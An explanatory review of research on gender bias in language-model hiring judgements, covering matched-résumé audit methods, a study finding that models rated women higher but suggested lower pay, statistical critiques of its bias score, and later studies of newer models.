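# Why language models may rate women as more qualified yet pay them less

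## How researchers test hiring judgements for gender bias

Some employers use large language models, programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text, to help sort job applications. A recruiter can paste in a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate, how qualified the candidate is, or what salary to offer. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*). Some audits have found that models rate women as more qualified than men but suggest lower salaries for them.

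Suppose a researcher gives a model an accountant's résumé under the name Emily Carter several times. The model rates the candidate 8.2 out of 10 on average and suggests a salary of $78,000. The researcher then changes only the name, to Jacob Carter, and repeats the test. The average rating is now 8.0 and the suggested salary is $79,500, so the model rates the woman slightly higher but suggests paying her $1,500 less. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) reported this double standard in real models, which rated women higher and hired them more often but suggested lower pay for them.

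### Changing nothing but the name

Economists developed the method before language models existed. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned a white-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. According to their 2003 working paper, they picked distinctive names from Massachusetts birth certificates, dropped the few that people in Chicago did not connect with the expected race, and sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 advertisements. About 10.1 percent of the résumés with white-sounding names got a callback, 50 percent more than the 6.7 percent for the others.

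Random assignment lets researchers make a causal claim. In ordinary employment data, a gap between two groups could come from anything that employers saw and researchers did not, such as a better interview or a more relevant previous job. When researchers assign names to résumés at random, both groups are equally likely to get strong and weak résumés, so on average only the names differ, and a gap too large to be luck must come from the names.

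Researchers can make a tighter comparison with a language model than with an employer, who would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. A model that gets each query separately has no record of the previous one, so a researcher can submit one résumé under both names and subtract one answer from the other. This is called a matched-résumé test. It is also cheap to run, so samples have grown. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) builds 48,048 male–female pairs from 6,006 real job postings.

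The causal claim covers only the effect of a particular name, in a particular prompt, on the model's answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they had measured callbacks and could not convert them into gaps in hiring or wages. They had also varied names, not race itself. Researchers can partly avoid the limits of callback data by asking a language model for a hypothetical salary, but changing a name is still not the same as changing gender itself.

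### What a gender cue carries with it

A gender cue is whatever tells the model the candidate's gender. Researchers mostly use first names, pronouns, honorifics or an outright statement.

First names are a realistic way to signal gender, since nearly every résumé has one. But readers also infer age and social class from a name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people perceived its race-coded names and found that perceived class tracked perceived race. Bertrand and Mullainathan had the same concern, so they compared their names by the education of the mothers who chose them, and found little relationship with callbacks. The problem is probably milder for gender, provided that the women's and men's names come from the same years and similar families.

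Names can also suggest age, which is easy to overlook when choosing them. Gerszberg and colleagues took their gendered names from the most popular baby names of the 2000s, such as Madison and Jacob, which keeps the apparent ages of the women and men close. For a second experiment, they drew gender-neutral names from births since 1910, including Marion, Johnnie and Tommie. If the results of the two experiments differ, the candidates' apparent ages could be part of the reason.

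The neutral names were included so that pronouns could indicate gender, as in "Jordan (she/her)" and "Jordan (he/him)". Using the same name keeps most of what it suggests about class and age constant. But the pronouns also draw attention to gender, and listing them may make a candidate seem younger or more politically liberal. Both versions would give that impression, though perhaps not equally.

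"Mrs." indicates marital status, which "Mr." does not. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested whether this affects salary estimates. Replacing "Ms." with "Mrs." significantly changed the pay gap in only one of five models, GPT-3.5, by $570 under one prompt and $452 under another. In their main experiment, however, the female and male versions differ in name, honorific, pronouns and descriptive words such as "empathetic" and "decisive", so a gap there is a response to all of these cues together.

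The most direct method is to state the candidate's gender, as Ul Haq and colleagues did in one arm of their study by adding it at the top of the CV. A label conveys little besides gender and leaves little doubt that the model has detected it, but few real applications include one.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how a user's gender is signalled can reverse the direction of the measured gap. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, signalling the user's gender or race through names, labels or earlier conversations, and also through dialect for race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, including all three for salary, at least two gender cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with margins of error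 that did not overlap. Names never went against the majority of gender cues, but this is only partly reassuring for tests that rely on names, because three of the cue sets were lists of names that affected the models almost identically. The users were also asking for advice about themselves, which is a different task from a manager assessing an applicant.

### Three questions, and two ways of asking

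Researchers test three kinds of hiring judgement. A selection is a decision about whether to hire or interview a candidate, or a choice between two candidates. A qualification rating is a score, usually from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. A pay judgement is a figure for salary or total compensation.

Ratings, hiring decisions and salaries can show different gender gaps simply because they are measured on different scales. A yes-or-no decision has a cut-off, so a slightly higher rating can change the outcome for a candidate near the cut-off but not for one far above it. Morla and colleagues collect both a decision and a 0–100 score for each hiring profile because a model could score two groups differently and still advance them equally often. Pay has no fixed maximum, and its range depends on the job. Gerszberg and colleagues therefore rescale the salary figures for each résumé before pooling them,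 since a few chief executives' salaries would otherwise outweigh those of entry-level workers.

Gerszberg and colleagues also put their three questions in separate queries. When the model names a salary, it has no access to its earlier rating, and the researchers tell it in the pay question that it has already found a candidate it is "excited" to hire. The double standard is therefore a pattern across many separate answers, and no single answer both rates a woman as better qualified and offers her less.

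Researchers also choose whether to show the model candidates one at a time or side by side. A model that scores them separately may give both Emily and Jacob an 8, because rounding can hide a slight preference. If it has to pick one of them, the same preference can produce a clear majority for one gender across repeated trials. But a forced choice between identical résumés also magnifies other influences, including which résumé came first.

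In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models the same hiring, lending and medical profiles in three formats: a rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four. They compared racial groups, but the lesson about format also applies to gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, but candidates at the top of the list gained about 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect comparable to or larger than any racial gap in the rankings. When the four profiles differed only by a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models tied them every time. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because they reasoned that a forced order over identical applications would reflect little except position. A researcher who wants a forced choice has to run each pair in both orders and average the results.

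### Two rounds of training

Two stages of training shape a model's answer about a candidate, so any explanation of a gender gap in those answers should distinguish between them.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and it can pick up whatever regularities connect names with occupations, praise and salaries. The result, called a pre-trained model or base model, only continues text. Given a résumé and a question, it may answer the question or carry on writing the résumé.

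Post-training turns a pretrained model into something an employer could use. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and on judgements by people or other models about which answers are better, until it follows instructions and behaves acceptably, which usually includes not discriminating. The models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested, including the "chat" version of Llama 2 and the "Instruct" version of Mistral 7B, had been through both stages. A gender gap in such a model's judgements could come from either stage, so a researcher has to compare the same model before and after post-training to tell which.

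### Two meanings of "bias"

In much of this literature, "bias" means a measured shift in the output when the gender cue changes. Gerszberg and colleagues, for example, call a result biased when a hiring outcome differs between genders by a statistically significant amount. In everyday speech, people use the word to accuse someone of unfairness.

Moving from the first sense to the second requires assuming that gender should make no difference to the answer. Tonneau and colleagues build that assumption into their definition and consider only questions where they think it holds. Keita and colleagues treat equal outputs as a baseline for measurement but do not claim that every departure from it is unfair.

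It seems hard to deny that offering matched candidates different salaries is unfair, since they have done the same work. People disagree more about selection, because some defend a modest preference for women in occupations that have long excluded them. A model can also pass a matched-résumé test and still disadvantage women as a group. For example, a model that marks down every career break might treat Emily and Jacob identically, but women would be marked down more often if they take more of the breaks.

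### Significant gaps and large gaps

Researchers assess separately whether a gap is real and how big it is. To help judge whether it is real, they calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the gender cue made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. They report the size of the gap, or effect size, in dollars, in rating points, or as a fraction of the ordinary variation in the answers.

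The two drift apart as samples grow. For a matched-résumé test, a simple test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar{G}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average gap between the two versions of a résumé, $s$ is the standard deviation of those gaps (how widely they scatter) and $n$ is the number of résumés. A $z$ beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the average pay gap is $100 and the standard deviation is $5,000. With 100 résumés $z$ is 0.2, which is nothing. With 10,000 it is 2, and with 40,000 it is 4, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. The gap is still $100.

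Less noise, like more data, makes it easier to detect a small gap. Ul Haq and colleagues compared GPT-6 Luna with JEV, a model that returns probabilities for preset answers and gives almost the same score every time. Labelling a CV female instead of male raised JEV's score by a statistically significant 0.12 points out of 100. The same change raised GPT-6 Luna's score by 0.33 points, but this was not significant because that model's scores vary about eight times more from run to run. These results don't show that JEV is the more biased of the two, or that GPT-6 Luna has no gap.

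Gerszberg and colleagues ran about 180,000 queries per model and calculated their bias score from p-values, so that a lower p-value means more bias. When there is a real gap, such a score tends to rise with the number of queries, even if the gap stays the same size. A model that ignored gender completely would also not reliably score zero, since chance alone often produces p-values well below 1. To judge how much a model favours men or women, readers need to know the size of the gaps.

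Gerszberg and colleagues made their 180,000 queries by reusing 120 résumés and a few dozen names, so the answers are not all independent evidence. Keita and colleagues have the same problem because they use twelve versions of every résumé, so they first average the answers for each candidate and then count candidates instead of answers.

The baseline researchers use for noise can also mislead them. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues took the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six race-and-gender groups and divided it by the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. They interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. Then they worked out that six draws of pure noise spread, on average, about 2.25 times as far apart as two draws, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six groups with two runs.

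Keita and colleagues found that when GPT-4o-mini played an ordinary recruiter, it set pay $899 a year higher on average for the male version of a résumé than for the female version. That gap is 1.2 percent of the average pay for the female versions, and about a third of a standard deviation of the gaps between matched versions. A single applicant would struggle to detect it, but an employer who used the model's figure for every offer would pay men that much more on average than women with matching résumés, year after year.

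## The study that found women rated higher and paid less

Gerszberg described the double-standard pattern in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2024, with Lo as adviser. The paper with Hamori and Lo came out in April 2026, but it draws on the thesis, and all its models date from 2023 or early 2024: Meta's Llama 2 in several sizes, Mistral 7B, Google's Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a public list of retired models, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 version in the study. The results therefore describe older models that few employers would choose now. Researchers have since put similar questions to language models. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* used pairs of CVs, and a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 answers, covered in Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), used salary questions.

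### The résumés, names and questions

Gerszberg and colleagues started with more than 2,000 real, anonymous résumés and kept five in each of 24 fields, including accounting, aviation, teaching and construction. They chose the ones whose text changed least when they converted the files and repaired the formatting. The 120 résumés are therefore the tidiest files in the collection and may not be typical of applicants. When a résumé had no target job, the researchers used the candidate's most recent job title. In those cases the model had a fairly easy decision, such as whether to hire a working accountant as an accountant.

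Each résumé appeared under 25 women's names, 25 men's names and 25 gender-neutral names, and each neutral name came in three versions, with she/her, he/him or they/them pronouns. The standard for "neutral" was loose enough that a name could qualify even if up to three-quarters of the babies given it were the same sex.

In every query, the model acted as a hiring manager looking for the most qualified candidates and answered one question. For selection, it decided whether to hire the candidate, given that spots were limited. For pay, it gave a total annual compensation. For the rating, it used a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 meant "completely unqualified" and 10 meant "overqualified". "Overqualified" is an odd label for the top of the scale, because employers often turn down overqualified applicants. A 9 for Emily and an 8 for Jacob could mean that she is the stronger candidate or that she is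 closer to being too senior for the job.

The researchers asked each question with four prompts: a plain one, one that requested reasons, one that mentioned the company's commitment to diversity, and one with both additions. Combining 120 résumés, 125 versions of the names, three questions and four prompts gives 180,000 queries per model. GPT-4 was too expensive to run on the full set, so the researchers tested it only on the neutral names with pronouns. Gemini's content filter blocked one healthcare résumé.

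For each question and prompt, the study compares about 3,000 answers for women with about 3,000 for men. The models answered each combination once, at a temperature of 1, which leaves a good deal to chance. When a model refused or replied in the wrong format, the researchers asked again until they had a usable answer. This keeps the data complete, but the results cannot show whether a model refused to name a salary more often for women than for men.

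### Putting salaries on one scale

Before pooling the salaries, the researchers converted each offer into a number that shows how far it lies from the average offer for the same résumé. If $C$ is an offer and $A_r$ is the average of all offers for résumé $r$, the standardised offer is

$$C_{\text{standard}} = \frac{C - A_r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\sigma_g^2}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the offers to gender group $g$ and $n$ is the number of groups.

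Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average offer for an accountant's résumé is $80,000, and the standard deviation is $5,000 for the women's versions and $3,000 for the men's. The squares of the two standard deviations are 25 million and 9 million. Their average is 17 million, and the square root of that is about $4,123, so an offer of $84,123 scores +1 and an offer of $75,877 scores −1.

One drawback of the conversion is that it hides the size of the gap in dollars. A $1,000 gap becomes 0.24 on the accountant's résumé but 0.05 on a résumé whose offers vary by $20,000. A model that gives nearly the same figure every time can therefore show a large standardised gap over a trivial amount of money.

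The researchers compared the standardised offers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is sensitive to any difference between two distributions, in shape as well as level. If a model offered every woman $80,000, half the men $70,000 and the other half $90,000, the averages would be equal, but with thousands of offers the p-value would be tiny. A significant result on pay therefore doesn't establish that women were offered less, which has to be checked by comparing the averages.

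### What the models answered

Gerszberg and colleagues found that, across all the models, a woman's chance of being hired was 14.46 percent higher than that of a man with the same résumé. If the models accepted 50 of 100 men, they would accept about 57 of 100 women. The biggest difference came from Llama 13B, which was up to three times as likely to hire women, but only under one of the altered prompts. The altered prompts may also have contributed to the 14.46 percent, which the researchers describe only as an aggregate across models. Qualification ratings also favoured women, by a smaller margin.

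On pay, five of the seven models offered women less than men on average. GPT-4 and Gemini did not. The widest gap came from Mistral, which offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men when the candidates had pronouns and the prompt included the diversity reminder. (In their introduction the researchers write of "pay gaps around 89 cents", but the gap is 11 cents.)

The Consulting figure comes from five résumés and is the widest gap among 1,248 comparisons (24 fields times 52 combinations of model, name set and prompt). The most extreme of so many small comparisons would probably look dramatic even if the underlying gap were modest. When the researchers pooled all the fields, the gap fell to under 3 cents on the dollar, or less than $2,400 on an $80,000 offer. That is much smaller than the 16-cent gap they cite for full-time workers in the United States.

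The study's charts use another measure of pay, the percentage of men's offers above the mean minus the same percentage for another gender. For Llama 7B and Mistral, the differences on this measure were about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. Stating gender explicitly may have a stronger effect than implying it with a name, but the two sets of names also differ in other ways, including the ages they suggest.

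When hiring, the models showed no consistent preference between men and non-binary (they/them) candidates. On pay, Llama 7B and Mistral consistently favoured men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 13B consistently favoured non-binary candidates. Llama 7B had the largest difference: the share of offers above the mean was almost 16 percentage points higher for men. The researchers suggest that the models may not have fully understood what "they/them" meant on a résumé.

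Ratings were more uniform, and non-binary candidates generally scored highest. With the plain prompt, their ratings differed significantly from men's in six of the seven models, while those of she/her candidates did so in only two. So whatever raises the ratings in these models does not seem to be specific to women.

### How many models show the whole pattern

An average over seven models can show a double standard even if no single model has one, because some models could favour women when hiring while others pay them less. The table below gives rounded p-values for the plain prompt as a rough check, with values under 0.05 in bold.

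| Model | Hiring, gendered names | Hiring, pronouns | Rating, gendered names | Rating, pronouns | Pay, gendered names | Pay, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.48 | **0.006** | **0.017** | **0.004** | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | **0.012** | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.062 | **<0.001** |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 0.052 | not tested | **0.037** | not tested | 0.16 |
| Llama "70B" | 0.13 | **0.047** | 0.069 | 0.31 | **<0.001** | **<0.001** |
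| Llama 13B | **<0.001** | **<0.001** | 0.074 | 0.40 | 0.11 | **0.038** |
| Llama 7B | 0.074 | 1.0 | **0.005** | 0.72 | **<0.001** | **<0.001** |
| Mistral | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.075 | 0.25 | **0.015** |

The rating and pay columns compare women with men. The hiring column for pronouns seems to come from a single test of all three pronoun groups, so a low value there could be due to the non-binary candidates.

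Of the 13 comparisons for each question, five are significant for hiring, four for ratings and seven for pay. Chance alone would produce about two significant results out of 39, and there are 16, so gender clearly affected some of the answers. But no model has a significant difference on all three questions with the same set of names. Llama 7B comes closest when given gendered names, with clear differences in ratings and pay and a difference in hiring that just misses the cut-off.

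The models that show a significant difference with both sets of names also differ by question. For hiring, only Llama 13B does. For ratings, only Gemini does, and it did not pay women less on average. For pay, only Llama 7B and the model labelled 70B do. The double standard in the averages comes partly from combining the results of different models.

The other models may still have treated women and men differently. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading a p-value above 0.05 as proof of no effect, and here the choice of test makes a gap easier to miss. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo's poster on the same project, *On Bias in Large Language Models*, specifies a rank-sum test for the ratings. That test pools the women's ratings from all 120 résumés and compares them with the men's, ignoring which ratings belong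 to the same résumé. The large differences between strong and weak résumés then count as noise, which a matched comparison would subtract. The study could also err in the other direction, because with only 25 names per group, a model's preference for one or two particular names could look like a gender effect.

In their abstract, the researchers attribute the double standard to "an LLM" without qualification. In their conclusion, they write "most models", which describes the data more accurately if they mean the direction of the averages.

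It is hard to be sure which model produced the row labelled "70B". The number stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, but Gerszberg and colleagues' list of versions gives the 13B model under both "13B" and "70B". This could be a typing error, because the two rows have very different results. For pay with gendered names, the p-value is 0.11 in one and about one in a billion in the other, and two runs of the same model would be unlikely to differ that much. However, a 70B model might not have fitted on the hardware they describe. Their machines had up to four graphics cards of 32 gigabytes each, or 128 gigabytes in total, and they did not compress the models. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70B model needs about 140 gigabytes, though they might have spread it over several machines. Because of this uncertainty, the row can't support any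 conclusion about whether larger models are fairer.

### A bias score made of p-values

On their poster, Gerszberg and colleagues call their bias score the primary contribution of the research. For one hiring question and $n$ gender groups, their definition amounts to

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} (1 - p_{ij})}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the p-value from comparing group $i$ with group $j$.

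The formula contains a small error. It divides by the number of pairs of groups, which would give an average if the sum included each pair once. As printed, the sum includes each pair twice, first as women against men and then as men against women, so the score can reach 2 instead of 1. The error doubles every score, so it doesn't affect comparisons between models.

Using $1 - p$ is a bigger problem, because the score grows with the number of answers even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model hires 52 percent of women and 50 percent of men. With 300 answers per group, the p-value is about 0.62, so $1 - p$ is 0.38. With 3,000 answers per group, $1 - p$ is 0.88, and with 30,000 it is practically 1. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warned on behalf of the American Statistical Association against using a p-value to measure the size of an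 effect.

The score is also least informative where the evidence of bias is strongest. With pronouns and the plain prompt, the p-value for the pay difference is 0.015 for Mistral and about four in a quadrillion for Llama 7B, yet their scores before any doubling are 0.985 and 1.000. Most of the scale covers results that could easily be chance. For Mistral's ratings with gendered names, the p-value fell from 0.98 with the plain prompt to 0.23 when the researchers asked for reasons. Neither is significant, but the score rose from 0.02 to 0.77. The researchers judged their altered prompts by whether this score went down, so some of the apparent successes and failures may be noise.

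The score is based on a misunderstanding of what a p-value measures. Gerszberg and colleagues describe it as the probability that two samples come from the same distribution. But the calculation assumes that they do, so its result can't be the probability that the assumption is true. A p-value of 0.40, for example, does not mean there is a 40 percent chance that the model ignores gender. Greenland and colleagues put this error first in their list of misinterpretations.

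The researchers also expect a model without bias to have a p-value of 1. But when there is no real difference, p-values are in theory spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bias score, $1 - p$, would average about 0.5 for a perfectly fair model. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, tested this by simulating thousands of comparisons between groups that did not differ. The p-values were spread evenly for independent tests on normally distributed data, but unevenly for skewed data, correlated tests and yes-or-no outcomes, so 0.5 is only a rough guide for salaries and hiring decisions. Still, even with 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes in each group, 5.6 percent of Bland's p-values were below 0.05, which would have given bias scores above 0.95.

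These problems mean the score can't be used to rank models by how biased they are. They don't affect the hiring rates or the salary averages, which don't depend on the score.

### What separate questions rule out

Gerszberg and colleagues argue that the higher hiring rate for women cannot explain their lower salaries, because they asked the hiring and salary questions independently. This does rule out two explanations. A model could not have offered Emily Carter less because it had just favoured her in the hiring decision. The pay gap also can't come from differences in who got the job. If a real company hired women more readily than men, its female employees might include more weak candidates, which could lower their average pay. But in the experiment, the models gave a salary for every résumé under every name, including candidates they would have rejected.

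The two results could still have a common cause, since a single association in the model could both favor women in hiring and lower their pay. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that women tend to accept lower offers. It might suggest a lower salary for Emily and also be more likely to hire her because she would cost less, without either answer influencing the other. A researcher could test this by stating a fixed salary in the hiring question and checking whether the preference for women shrinks.

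The wording of the pay question could also link higher ratings to lower pay, because it says that the model is already excited about the candidate. If the model expresses excitement about women more readily than about men, that excitement is weaker evidence of a woman's ability, which could lead to a lower offer. This is speculation, and the study has no data on it, but asking the questions separately would not prevent this effect.

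The researchers also sum up their result by saying that men need fewer qualifications to earn higher salaries. The experiment can't show this, because it never varied the qualifications. Testing it would require stronger and weaker versions of the same résumé, to measure how much better a woman's has to be to get her the same offer as a man.

### The authors' two conjectures

Gerszberg and colleagues expected the models to favour men throughout, in line with documented biases in society. They offer two explanations for why the models favoured women in hiring and ratings instead, and present both as speculation.

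They first suggest that a model may be "overcompensating" when it detects a risk of giving a biased answer, either as a precaution or as something like affirmative action. On this explanation, a question about whether to hire a woman resembles a test for discrimination, so the model leans too far in her favour. They do not say whether it would have learned this in post-training or from its original training text.

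The second is that their questions give only a shallow view of the model and don't reveal "deeper, implicit biases". They cite *Probing Explicit and Implicit Gender Bias through LLM Conditional Text Generation* (2023), in which Dong, Wang and colleagues asked six versions of Llama to continue sentences about "my friend" without mentioning the friend's gender. Dong and colleagues checked the finished text for words such as "she" and "he", and measured the probability the model assigned to each of these as the next word. Sometimes the probabilities strongly favoured one gender although the text contained no gendered words, as in a sentence about a friend feeding a mouse to a snake.

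That experiment shows that a model's output can conceal a leaning, but it involved guessing an unknown person's gender. A claim that models have a hidden bias against women when judging job candidates whose gender they have been given would need separate evidence.

Both conjectures are meant to explain why the models favoured women. The researchers don't separately explain the lower pay, presumably because it was the only result they had expected.

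## Do other studies find that models favour women when choosing candidates?

Most later studies also find that models favour women, but usually by less than the 14.46 percent that Gerszberg and colleagues reported. The gap is widest when a model has to pick one of two candidates and small when it judges each candidate alone. The main contrary evidence is an experiment on Indian job adverts, in which some models usually chose the man.

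### Choosing between two CVs

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, a 2025 preprint that *PeerJ Computer Science* published in 2026, David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that a stronger CV would help the woman once and the man once. He used ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions and obtained about 30,700 usable decisions.

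The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. All 22 models favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Women were also chosen more often in all 70 professions, though the difference for carpenters could be due to chance. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the women's share rose to 58.9 percent. The preference came from the gender cues rather than the CVs, because the gap disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and used each label equally often for men and women.

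The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, and only one of the 22 tended to choose the second. If the effects of order and gender add up, a woman listed first would be chosen about 70 percent of the time and a woman listed second about 43 percent. An employer who always listed the woman second would then choose more men than women, even with models that favour women.

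Language models wrote all the CVs from similar prompts, so the two candidates were unusually evenly matched. A name has the most influence on close decisions, so the 56.9 percent figure probably overstates how often gender would decide between two ordinary applicants. It may be a better guide to the last round of hiring, since, as Rozado points out, finalists tend to have similar qualifications.

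Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on a wider set of choices in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a follow-up for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. In 12 scenarios where being chosen was good, such as for a promotion or a mortgage, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time, or 54.1 percent without an explicit gender line. In another 12 where being chosen was bad, such as for a layoff or an eviction, they picked the man 51.3 percent of the time. If the models had a general tendency to spare women, that gap should have been bigger. But the order effect also mostly vanished in the bad scenarios, so perhaps the documents in those cases made the choice clearer and other factors had less effect.

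### Judging one candidate at a time

Rozado also had the 22 models rate the CVs from the hiring experiment one by one, on a scale from 1 to 10. The women's versions averaged 8.65 and the men's 8.61, a gap equivalent to one extra point for one in every 25 women's CVs. The difference was statistically significant across all the ratings together but not for any single model.

The same models show a clear preference in one test and almost none in the other partly because a forced choice magnifies a slight preference, but that may not be the whole explanation. If the models always chose the CV they would have rated higher, the rating gap of 0.09 standard deviations would lead them to choose women about 53 or 54 percent of the time, but they chose women 57 percent of the time. Either rounding hid part of the preference in the ratings, or seeing a woman and a man side by side strengthens it.

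Models also slightly favour women when they score résumés from 0 to 100. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They assigned work experience, education and skills at random and used names to signal gender and race. All five models scored women higher, according to the researchers' own summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). For GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap was 0.45 points, about the same proportion of the scale as Rozado's 0.04 points out of 10.

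That average combines very different gender gaps for Black and white candidates. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Women therefore scored 0.68 points higher than men among Black candidates, but only 0.22 higher among white ones. Two audits of the same model could find quite different gender gaps just because one used more Black-sounding names.

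Small differences in score matter most near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80 points, about 35 percent of the applicants would pass. An and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would raise the chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lower it by 1.4 for Black men.

In an earlier study, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) similarly found that models rated women and racial minorities more highly for school teaching jobs, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi note in *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025). But not all tests that rate candidates one at a time find a clear gap. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found little or no evidence of discrimination against women in the average scores that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave freelancers.

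### Models released in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, in which Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 13 models released from 2023 to 2026. Each model assessed one candidate at a time for an entry-level job in the United States and answered yes or no to a phone screen. In the table below, a positive number means the model answered yes more often for women than for men.

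| Model | Release | Candidates accepted | Women's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | +5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 57% | +1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 35% | +0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 51% | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 45% | +0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45% | +0.68 |
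| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | +2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | +0.41 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 49% | +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 81% | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | +0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | +0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

Women's average lead is 2.3 points for the 2024 models, 0.8 for the 2025 models and 0.3 for the 2026 models. Claude 3 Haiku accounts for much of the drop, but without it the 2024 average would still be 1.1. The preference for women seems to have weakened but not disappeared. This trend is only suggestive, because the developers and model sizes differ from year to year, and the four 2026 models don't include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

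These gaps are also small compared with the 14.46 percent that Gerszberg and colleagues found. Claude 3 Haiku was about 26 percent more likely to accept a woman than a man, but no other model that favoured women did so by more than 5 percent. For the 2026 models, the figure was about 1 percent or less.

Gao and colleagues' study is weak evidence that models from 2023 favoured men. They describe their results as a reversal, with an early model that favoured men and later ones that mostly favour women, but the early model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is the only one from 2023 in their test. It accepted 91 percent of candidates, so its preference for men shows up only among the few it rejected. An and colleagues also found that the same model scored women higher.

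A model can respond to names even when its average gender gap is near zero. GPT-5.4 mini gave the woman and the man different answers in about 7 percent of the pairs, but it favoured the woman almost exactly as often as the man. An employer checking only for a gender gap would not notice that some applicants would have had a different answer under another name.

In *Monocultural Biases*, the newest study of choices between two candidates, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found that models tended to prefer women. They tested ten open models from 2025 or later on jobs in 76 mostly graduate occupations. In each test, they changed the name and graduation year on one of two profiles to signal race, gender and age, and showed the two profiles in both orders. The post-trained version of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, an outlier, chose the changed profile 9.8 percentage points more often when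 it had a woman's name. The other profile had a random name, so this is roughly comparable to choosing a woman over a man 60 percent of the time.

Results for other 2026 models are mixed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored women higher on Japanese résumés. Ul Haq and colleagues measured a small lead for women in GPT-6 Luna, but it could have been chance.

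### The Indian job adverts

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi ran a much larger experiment, with 332,044 adverts from the Indian government's job portal. They showed each advert to six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked, without providing CVs, whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates. The women's share of the recommendations ranged from 1.4 percent for Ministral to 87.3 percent for Gemma.

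In their abstract, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi write that most of the models tended to favour men. Their detailed results don't support this, because three of the six models recommended the woman for most adverts. The results also change considerably with the order of "Mr." and "Ms." The table gives the percentage of recommendations that went to the woman in each order, and the average of the two.

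| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3 | 99.2 | 93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 99.5 | 86 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 79.6 | 70 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4 | 99.9 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 41.1 | 41 |
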